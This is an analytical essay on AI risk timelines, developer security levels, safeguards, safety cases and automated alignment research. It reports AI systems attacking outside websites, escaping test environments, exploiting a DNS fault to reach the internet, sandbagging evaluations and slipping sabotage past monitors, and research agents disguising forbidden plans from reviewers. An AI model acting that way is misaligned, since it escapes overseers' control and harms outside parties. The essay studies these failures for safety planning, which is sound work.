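The general argument is more convincing than the dates. As long as chips accumulate during a pause, a paused country can restart faster each month, and its rival has less time to react. This suggests that a pause should also limit new chips. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Inspectors could also start counting chips sooner than they could start other kinds of verification.

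Without such a limit, a pause also delays dangerous AI by less time than the pause lasts. On Gan's full-speed path, getting from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months. After a 12-month pause, the same path takes only 11.2 months by his formulas, because the leader restarts with four times the computing power. The total is then 23.2 months, so the pause adds about five months of warning.

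## How early must developers start work on security, safeguards and safety cases?

A frontier developer can take some measures to protect its models faster than a parliament can, because it runs its own computers, chooses what to release, can change its plans quickly and does not need a law or treaty to act. Other measures take longer because they require chips and buildings that do not exist yet.

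Security stops outsiders from stealing a model and the model from escaping. Safeguards stop a deployed model from doing harm. A safety case is the argument, backed by evidence, that the security and safeguards are good enough for a particular model.

### Security against the strongest attackers

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model anywhere, free of the developer's monitoring and access limits. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, says that while the weights are secure, a developer can choose to release the model, restrict it or wait. The developer loses that choice once somebody has copied the weights or a very capable model has copied itself.

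In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels. A developer reaches a level when it can probably stop the attackers listed beside it:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers, in their routine operations |
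| SL5 | The same state hackers, when the weights are a top priority |

According to SecurityWeek, the RAND team thought some of the measures needed could take five years, including hardware that keeps the weights encrypted but can still decrypt them for processing. The team also judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. This is a problem for agents, because much of their useful work happens online.

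A developer can make progress on the lower levels by changing its policies or buying existing products. It can let fewer employees read the weights, require two people to approve any transfer, and encrypt stored copies. It can do most of this in weeks or months.

METR's examples of the additional measures SL5 needs include extreme isolation of the stored weights, physical protection, and chips mathematically proven to behave as specified. Someone has to design and manufacture these chips before the developer can replace the ones it already owns. METR thought that companies might be unable to reach SL5 without federal help, and that some of the technology still had to be invented.

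METR also gives the example of limiting how fast data can leave a data centre, which shows why security conflicts with ordinary business. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. If the data centre can send out only 10 kilobytes a second, a thief needs more than six years to extract them. But that is only about 2,000 words a second, which might serve a few hundred customers at once. Raising the limit to a megabyte a second lets the data centre serve a hundred times as many customers, but it also cuts the time needed for the theft to 23 days. A company can't simply add such a limit to a data centre that serves millions of people. It has to plan separate buildings for its most dangerous models, or find a way to tell outgoing answers from stolen weights.

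*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level, SL5, into a list of requirements. The first version has 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce, because developers have to plan those years ahead. Its target for reaching SL5 is 2028 or 2029. That agrees with RAND's estimate of five years, counted from 2024, but the two aren't independent because the standard builds on RAND's work. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5, which suggests that he doesn't expect companies to reach it alone.

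Even perfect protection for model weights wouldn't stop the know-how that makes models better from leaking. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways this can happen. An employee can give away some of this know-how in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. Researchers need it to do their jobs, so a company can't withhold it from them.

Anthropic's position in late 2026 shows how security work can fall behind AI progress. Rodriguez reports that the company planned to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers by the time AI doubled the pace of the company's research. Its latest share-offering document says AI has now doubled that pace and the company is evaluating the implications. If the plan requires something like SL5, the standard's target date is one to three years too late. The gap may be smaller, because *Anthropic Responsible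 Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry names SL4.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would hold back its newest model while researchers developed new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a delay of more than a month, possibly the same one, to make the weights harder to steal. Six weeks is long enough to restrict access and rebuild a network, but far too short to develop a new chip.

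### Twenty months from definition to working safeguards

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are the best-documented case of a developer defining safeguards before it needed them. The company introduced the term "AI Safety Level" in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL-3 deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse a model, and security safeguards had to protect its weights well against non-state attackers. Both became compulsory for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

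That version took effect on 14 May 2025, when all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it as a precaution, twenty months after defining the standard.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers. These are separate models that read what a user asks and what the main model answers, and block the exchange if it looks like help with a weapon. They went through several stages:

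1. Anthropic built a prototype and invited outsiders to attack it. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that gets the model to answer every forbidden question. Nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.
2. In January 2025 the company published its research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, with a lighter version. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the computing cost.
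3. In February anyone could attack a demonstration for a week. Four people got through all eight of its levels.
4. In May the classifiers went into use with Claude Opus 4.

Engineers spent much of this time reducing false positives, which matter a lot when almost every request is innocent. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest stops 95 dangerous requests and about 38,000 harmless ones. Engineers have to keep adjusting and retesting the classifier, because loosening it lets weapons questions through and tightening it drives customers away.

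Testing a safeguard against attackers also takes time. One that has survived two days of attacks may fail in the second month, and the developer can find that out only by waiting or by fitting far more attacks into each day. Anthropic has been trying to fit in more attacks. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, included building an internal method that would find at least as many ways round its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the outside participants in its bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set this goal on 19 February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 and only "moderate confidence" of meeting it, and finished on 6 October, almost three months early. It checked the result using bounties that ran from April to September, so outside testing still took up most of the seven and a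 half months between setting the goal and meeting it.

Meeting one goal early is encouraging but is weak evidence about the others. Anthropic archives goals when it completes them or changes them substantially, so it may not have met a goal that is no longer on the current list. thezvi reads the whole policy as a plan that Anthropic can rewrite at any time, not as a set of commitments.

Twenty months may overstate how long such work has to take. For most of that period Anthropic had no model that needed ASL-3, and a company in a hurry could have run some stages at the same time. But ASL-3 was easier than ASL-4, and a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had still not specified what ASL-4 would require. The classifiers are also designed to detect people with bad intentions. If an agent is causing harm on its own, there may be no suspicious request to block, so safeguards have to be based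 on the agent's actions.

### What does a safety case have to argue?

The easiest safety argument is that a model can't do the dangerous thing, which a developer can support by showing that the model fails tests of that ability. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, once testing no longer showed that a model was clearly below a capability threshold, the company had to treat it as having crossed that threshold. A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable must argue either that the model would not cause a disaster although it could, or that people would stop it if it tried.

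*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases. It follows the UK AI Safety Institute in defining a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Anthropic estimates that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, it would end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

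Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is the nearest thing to a full example. Its argument about models with bad aims of their own takes up about seventy pages and rests on eight claims, among them that:

- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide
- the expected harm from misalignment Anthropic already knows about is low
- severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely
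- if Anthropic has missed it, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe

These claims need very different evidence. For the first, the company must test whether a model can act or reason without its monitors noticing. For the third, it relies on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and an assessment of the finished model. The last claim depends on the monitoring, access limits and reviews around the model.

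Such claims are hard to combine into one number. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has hidden bad aims, and a 40% chance that safeguards would fail against it. Multiplying the two gives a 2% risk of catastrophe, but this is right only if the 40% is the failure rate against a model that has already fooled the alignment tests. The developer can measure that rate only on models it knows about, and a model able to fool the tests is probably also better than those models at evading monitors. The true risk could be anywhere up to 5%. Anthropic lists a version of this problem among the report's limitations, conceding that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

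This work is slow because much of the evidence has to come from the model itself. A company can outline the argument and build its monitors in advance, but it can't assess the alignment of a model it hasn't trained. Each new model then needs its own assessment. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi, and at the latest pace the task horizon grows roughly two- to threefold between reports. METR's review of Anthropic also took 11 weeks, and it examined only one question, the speed of Anthropic's research.

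People also do not agree on what a good safety case for AI looks like. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still called the debate about them for frontier AI "nascent" and proposed rethinking its foundations.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most proposals have applied safety cases to deployment, but a model can do damage before anyone deploys it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

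1. The team running the training explains how it will keep the model aligned, contained and monitored.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

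The guidelines give fairly specific technical advice. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to hide its plans. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment.

A company can introduce a procedure like this quickly. By 18 November, seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes already in use. It is less clear that the arguments are good. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power. The people with a veto also work for the company, though auditors and a board committee are supposed to get access.

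Two weeks later, OpenAI's leaders went further, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They suggested that every company should prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They left open who would enforce this.

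### How fast did developers move in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might pose a far greater hacking threat than any earlier model. This gave developers a reason to hurry. The dates below come mainly from three OpenAI posts: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

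| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| After the attack | OpenAI stops research runs that let frontier models execute code or reach the internet, and pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security rules |
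| 18 August | Many Astra workloads are still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large reinforcement learning run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra its first Critical model |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |

Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. In one test, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the computer's browser opened a single file.

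Only 27 days passed between the "cannot rule out" statement and release. In that time OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, moved work into more isolated environments and tested its protections against misuse. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI could do this so quickly because most of the work had started earlier. It had been adding cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as High, the level below Critical. It credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running alignment projects. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had also established sixteen months earlier that a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release, so the company did not have to decide that in August. The 27 days measure how fast OpenAI could finish and extend its safeguards,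 and are a poor guide to how long it would take to build them from nothing.

Anthropic also had incidents, reporting on 30 July that its models had got into three organisations' real computer systems during security tests because a contractor's test environment mistakenly had internet access. According to Hindustan Times, sessions in which four of its models left their test environments lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed a month later. The company halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments.

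Disconnecting a test environment from the internet is easy once somebody has noticed that it is connected. But Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both in documents published with earlier models but still didn't have a reliable fix, and even a large emergency engineering effort might not produce one.

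### Was fast also adequate?

OpenAI has some good evidence that it was. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack by giving the models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

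These are large improvements, but a determined attacker will try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure would be over 99%. Classifiers and account monitoring should catch some of what gets through. Tests can also miss rare failures, which become more likely to occur once many customers are running the model.

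More worryingly, Astra became harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, the model is less likely than its predecessor to mention incriminating things in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that the model did this under instruction and that it breaks fewer rules overall. Still, OpenAI was releasing a model that could sometimes defeat monitoring, which the company had just made a central part of its response.

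In August OpenAI said it had designed the controls on its rebuilt research network so that no single compromised component could give a model unauthorised access to the internet. On 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got limited access anyway by exploiting a fault in the settings for DNS, the internet's address book. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it now trains frontier models without any live internet connection.

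The emergency measures therefore took about four months to reach their present form, and did so only after a second failure. I think the August work was adequate for the faults OpenAI had already found. Its later tests showed that the safeguards it used for public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not applied them to all of its research, and extending an existing safeguard is quick.

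Undetected faults are the harder problem. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened (Fortune, 2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents, and that company officials learned of this only weeks before it became public in September. A control that works in 35 seconds does little to help during the months before anyone notices the fault.

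### When would the work have to begin?

Counting back from the dates that the latest pace implies, May 2027 for a work-month horizon and May 2028 for a work-year, gives the last month in which a developer could start and still finish in time:

| Work | Time it takes | Latest start for a work-month | Latest start for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and monitoring, at OpenAI's pace in 2026 | 4 months | January 2027 | January 2028 |
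| New safeguards, at Anthropic's pace for ASL-3 | 20 months | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| The slowest parts of SL5 security | 5 years | May 2022 | May 2023 |

The deadlines for starting the slowest security work passed before RAND had defined the security levels. Even if the horizon goes back to doubling every seven months and the danger level is a horizon of one work-year, giving 38 months of warning, the work had to begin by January 2025. A developer that has missed these deadlines can still restrict what its models connect to and who can access them, though this would reduce convenience and sales. These restrictions may stop many attackers, but probably not a government that has made stealing the weights a priority.

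The last part of a safety case can't start until the model is finished. If an outside review of each new model took 11 weeks, as long as METR spent at Anthropic, the longest task horizon among other developers' models would grow by about 60% while the developer waited, and a rival that skipped the review would be that far ahead.

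## How much of alignment research has to be done in sequence?

Security and safeguards limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, but developers also need ways to stop models from misbehaving. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. When Anthropic traced its 2026 incidents partly to motivated reasoning, it had no reliable fix because nobody had invented one.

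Serial time is the part of a project's duration that more people or computers cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before. If alignment research requires a long series of such steps, a government cannot wait until the danger is close and then make up the lost time by hiring ten thousand researchers.

### Why might calendar time be irreplaceable?

The argument has four steps:

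1. Some alignment problems need a series of ideas, each building on the last.
2. Extra researchers hardly shorten such a series, because nobody can start on the fourth idea before someone has had the third.
3. Building more capable AI depends less on long series of ideas, so money and chips do speed it up.
4. Calendar time before dangerous AI arrives is therefore a resource that money cannot replace.

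Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gave an early argument that alignment needs a lot of sequential research in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). (FAI means friendly AI, which would be safe for people.) He thought humanity would most likely fail because of the "total serial research depth" needed for a theory of how an AI can improve itself and keep its goals. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, Katja Grace restates his reasoning that if safety depends more than AI in general on insights that build on one another, a faster economy helps AI more than it helps safety.

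In 2022 Nate Soares, also of MIRI, illustrated the idea with invented numbers in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that 180 people can do in parallel. The other 100 form four 25-year chains, each of which must be done in order. The project then takes at least 25 years, however many people join. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, a researcher who brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish, even if the same research completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work. Soares was answering colleagues who defended work that makes AI more capable on the grounds that it helps alignment even more.

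He thinks many people can share the work of observing how present models behave, but that theory is harder to divide. In the worst case, a field has to train a new generation of researchers on half-right ideas before anyone sees what is wrong with them. *Ways to buy time*, one of two forum posts from the same year, recommended that more alignment researchers try to delay dangerous AI instead of doing technical work.

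How much the argument matters depends on how long the chains are, which nobody has measured. Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, accepted serial depth as a reason to start early but was less certain of it than of anything else on his list. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. At the latest pace, the task horizon would double 83 times in Soares's 25 years and fewer than seven times in two years. The longest warning time in the earlier table is 38 months, far short of 25 years, and the rest are two years or less.

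Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in Yudkowsky's thread that the case against economic growth depends on a long list of claims all being true. Yudkowsky replied that he put the odds at between two and four to one in favor of the claim about parallel work. A commenter on *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* points to a later podcast interview in which Christiano appears to reject that claim too.

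The third step looks weak. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how similar limits could affect technological progress once AI has automated research. Soft limits would slow the resulting explosion of progress, and hard limits would prevent it. If alignment and capability research need equally long chains of sequential work, the limits delay the danger along with the solution. But capability research has doubled the task horizon every few months despite any limits it has met so far, so nobody can count on such limits to slow it now.

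### How much can extra help save?

Computer designers have a formula for this. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. Suppose a job takes T months, a share s of it is serial, and extra help makes the rest go n times as fast. Amdahl's law then gives:

total time = T × (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T × s. Take a five-year research programme that is 30% serial:

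| Speed-up of the parallel part | Total months | Doublings of the task horizon at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 16.7 |
| 2 times | 39 | 10.8 |
| 5 times | 26.4 | 7.3 |
| 10 times | 22.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 times | 18.4 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 18 | 5 |

Even with unlimited parallel help, this programme would take 18 months, enough time for the best task horizon to double five times, from 40 hours to 1,280. The trend gives about 18 months of warning before the horizon reaches a work-year, so the programme would finish in time only if it started at once with more help than anyone could organise. If the danger level is a work-month, the warning is five months, and the programme would finish too late whatever its budget. A five-year programme can fit into five months only if less than about a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence.

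If horizons go back to doubling every seven months and the dangerous horizon is one work-year, the warning is 38 months. Alignment research could then finish within that time if the parallel part went slightly more than twice as fast.

The first people added also save the most time. Doubling the speed of the parallel part saves 21 months, as much as all further speedups combined. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of only 300 full-time technical safety researchers. A field that small may be far from its serial limit, in which case hiring would still shorten the work a great deal. But Amdahl's law overstates the gain from adding people because, unlike processors, new researchers need training and take up their colleagues' time.

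The 30% figure is an assumption. At 10% the minimum would be 6 months, and at 50% it would be 30 months. Serial work can determine how long the research takes even when it is a tiny share of the total labour. In Soares's example, each 25-year chain is 2.5% of the 1,000 person-years.

### Must some research wait for more capable models?

Many people who disagree with Soares think the early years are worth less than he supposes, because much of the work cannot start yet. One commenter on his note gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers can interpret most of the features in a larger network trained on varied photographs, but not those that a small network learns from handwritten digits, so spending more years on the small network would not have helped.

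*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes a similar view. Current methods depend on people supervising the model, and people will not be able to supervise models much more capable than themselves. But the essay treats this as a machine-learning problem that scientists can study experimentally as models advance.

Early results may also stop applying to newer models. Suppose a technique has a one-in-four chance of failing each time developers move to a new generation. It then has a 42% chance of still working after three generations, so somebody has to retest it on each one. Ord calls the wider problem nearsightedness. People who work on a distant danger may pick the wrong problem, or solve one that better tools would later make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and recommended building up skills,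 funds and people first.

This is a good reason to doubt the value of starting very early, but it makes the months just before the danger more valuable. Suppose an 18-month chain of research can begin only when agents reach a horizon of 160 hours, which is about seven months away at the latest pace. By the end of the chain, agents would have a horizon of 5,120 hours, more than two and a half work-years. Soares expected little time to remain once such systems exist.

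Another commenter hopes for "alignment escape velocity", in which researchers use each generation of aligned AI to work out how to align the next one before anyone builds it. They would only need methods that work on the next generation, rather than a theory that covers every future system. Developers may have to agree to delay a new generation if the alignment work for it isn't finished.

A third reply is that engineering work is easy to divide among many people, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Someone in the same thread answered that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Once researchers know in principle how to do it, a large workforce could build and refine the solution. Putting serial work first is also difficult in practice, because people may need the results of parallel work to find out which problems are serial.

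### What happened to OpenAI's four-year deadline?

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much more capable than people. It set up a Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it with a great deal of computing power.

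Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their Superalignment team ten months into its four-year plan. The plan's deadline would have fallen in July 2027, two months after AI agents would reach a task horizon of one work-month at the latest pace.

This failure is weak evidence about whether four years is long enough, because nobody completed the attempt. It does show a danger specific to serial work: when a team breaks up, its successors may have to repeat steps that existed only in the members' heads. In this case much of the plan survived, because Leike moved to Anthropic and continued automated alignment research there.

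The deadline also came with no agreed test of success, so even if the team had lasted until 2027, people could still have argued about whether it had solved the problem. Anthropic's goal for attacking its own classifiers was much narrower, but the company could count the results.

### Can AI do the serial steps faster?

AI can add parallel labour, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model. Saving serial time is harder, because the copies must also finish each step sooner than a person would. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that the work may be enormous and that humans are slow and scarce. He focuses on building an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. With such a system, people could achieve at least as much as they would have alone, but much faster.

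Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) noted that the company's models already help to develop their successors and asked whether they could help alignment researchers as much. In the experiment it announced, agents worked on the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents did better than human researchers. The paper also says that the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, which suggests that a shortage of labour limits much of today's work more than the need to do it in sequence.

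A larger test followed in August 2026, from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later gave it a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The ten were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the work went as follows:

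1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more worked side by side. Each chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks and posted it where all five agents could see it. The agents then began another round, for up to 48 hours.

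The score for each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that the training closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The evaluator combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on just one benchmark. It also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

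According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and for almost every failure they reduced bad behaviour in Petri, which tests models in simulated conversations designed to elicit it.

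### Did the agents beat human researchers?

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, passing it after an average of 6.4 hours.

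Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for good reasons. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents made about 150 attempts at each failure and learned from every score. Picking the best of many attempts also tends to select a score inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error moved each score by about three points, the best would still look roughly eight points better than it was. The volunteers also may not represent the strongest researchers, who have more time and resources at a frontier developer.

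Anthropic's most striking figures need similar care. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs. These runs did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction, so the agents did not need a person to suggest a promising method. People had still chosen the failures and the benchmarks, which is a large part of the research.

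How fast the agents went from one attempt to the next matters most for serial time. Five agents made about 150 attempts in 48 hours, or about thirty rounds each, and each round could build on earlier results. A person who needed a week per round would take seven months to do the same number. So AI can already speed up a chain of experiments, at least when each experiment takes half an hour and ends in a score.

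The agents have also worked on something closer to a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced those numbers. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not apply to alignment as a whole.

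### Which steps would stay slow?

Experiments can take much longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to see them reliably. If the agents' own work takes no longer than before, thirty rounds would take:

| Length of each experiment | Time for thirty rounds | Doublings at 3.6 months |
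|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 days | 0.02 |
| 1 day | 1 month | 0.3 |
| 1 week | 7 months | 1.9 |
| 2 weeks | 14 months | 3.8 |

Thinking faster saves little time on the work in the bottom rows, which is nearly all waiting. Running more experiments at once helps only if researchers can choose them without knowing earlier results. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that the long runs go to the best candidates. They did not test whether their fixes still work after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on the fixes.

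Human review would also slow the research. Three days of review after each of thirty rounds would turn the two-day search into a three-month one. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using AI monitors, which found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring or hide its failed runs. People would then have to check more of the work themselves while agents produced it faster.

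Conceptual work, such as deciding what it means for a model to be honest, often has no quick test. Suppose a research project has ten sequential steps and an agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right. With a reliable test, the agent can repeat any step it fails, and it needs about twenty tries in total if the tries are independent. Without a test, it can't tell which steps went wrong, and the chance that all ten are right is less than one in a thousand.

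Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues examine this danger in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that automation could fail even if the AI agents doing the research don't sabotage it and are able to find a solution. Alignment includes vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next model was safe. Benchmarks protected Chen's experiment from much of this problem, but agents have no benchmark to optimise for when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built one.

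Good experiments need conceptual work too. A commenter in the forum thread *Can we safely automate alignment research* expects that some existing studies do not measure what their authors think they measure. For instance, Chen and colleagues define deception as stating something a model privately knows to be false, so testing for deception requires a sound account of what a model knows. The commenter adds that, unless developers get lucky, they cannot train an AI to answer such conceptual questions well mainly by rewarding it for experimental results.

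The 18 serial months of the earlier programme might consist of eight months of thinking, six of waiting for experiments and four of human checking. If AI made the thinking ten times as fast, the total would fall to 10.8 months, or three doublings of the task horizon instead of five. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiments and checking would still take ten months.

A speed-up also helps only if alignment research gains more from it than capability research does. If AI halved the serial part to nine months but also halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, agents' task horizons would still double five times before the programme finished. Chen and colleagues worry that capability research will gain more, because feedback on it is easier to get.

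AI agents may help last with the longest steps in alignment research. Because agents usually finish tasks faster than people do, one with a 40-hour horizon could already shorten many week-long steps, provided that its horizon is as long in alignment research as in software. Kwa warns in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Developing a single idea that takes a theorist a year would require an agent with a work-year horizon, and if agents also become dangerous at that horizon, the help would arrive at the same time as the danger. Researchers could get help sooner by dividing such problems into shorter steps and devising a test for each one, but nobody yet knows how to do that for the conceptual problems.

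## How far below the danger level would a trigger have to sit?

A response that takes longer than the warning time can still be ready if people start it sooner, while agents are further from the danger level. How low the trigger has to be depends on how many times the task horizon doubles while people respond:

margin = (response time + measurement lag) ÷ doubling time

trigger = danger level ÷ 2^margin

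The lag counts because agents keep improving while people wait for a published estimate.

Take a danger level of a work-year (2,000 hours), a response that takes 12 months, and no lag. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 3.3 times during the response, which makes it ten times as long. The response therefore has to start when agents reach about 200 hours. Slower responses need lower triggers:

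| Response | Time it takes | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
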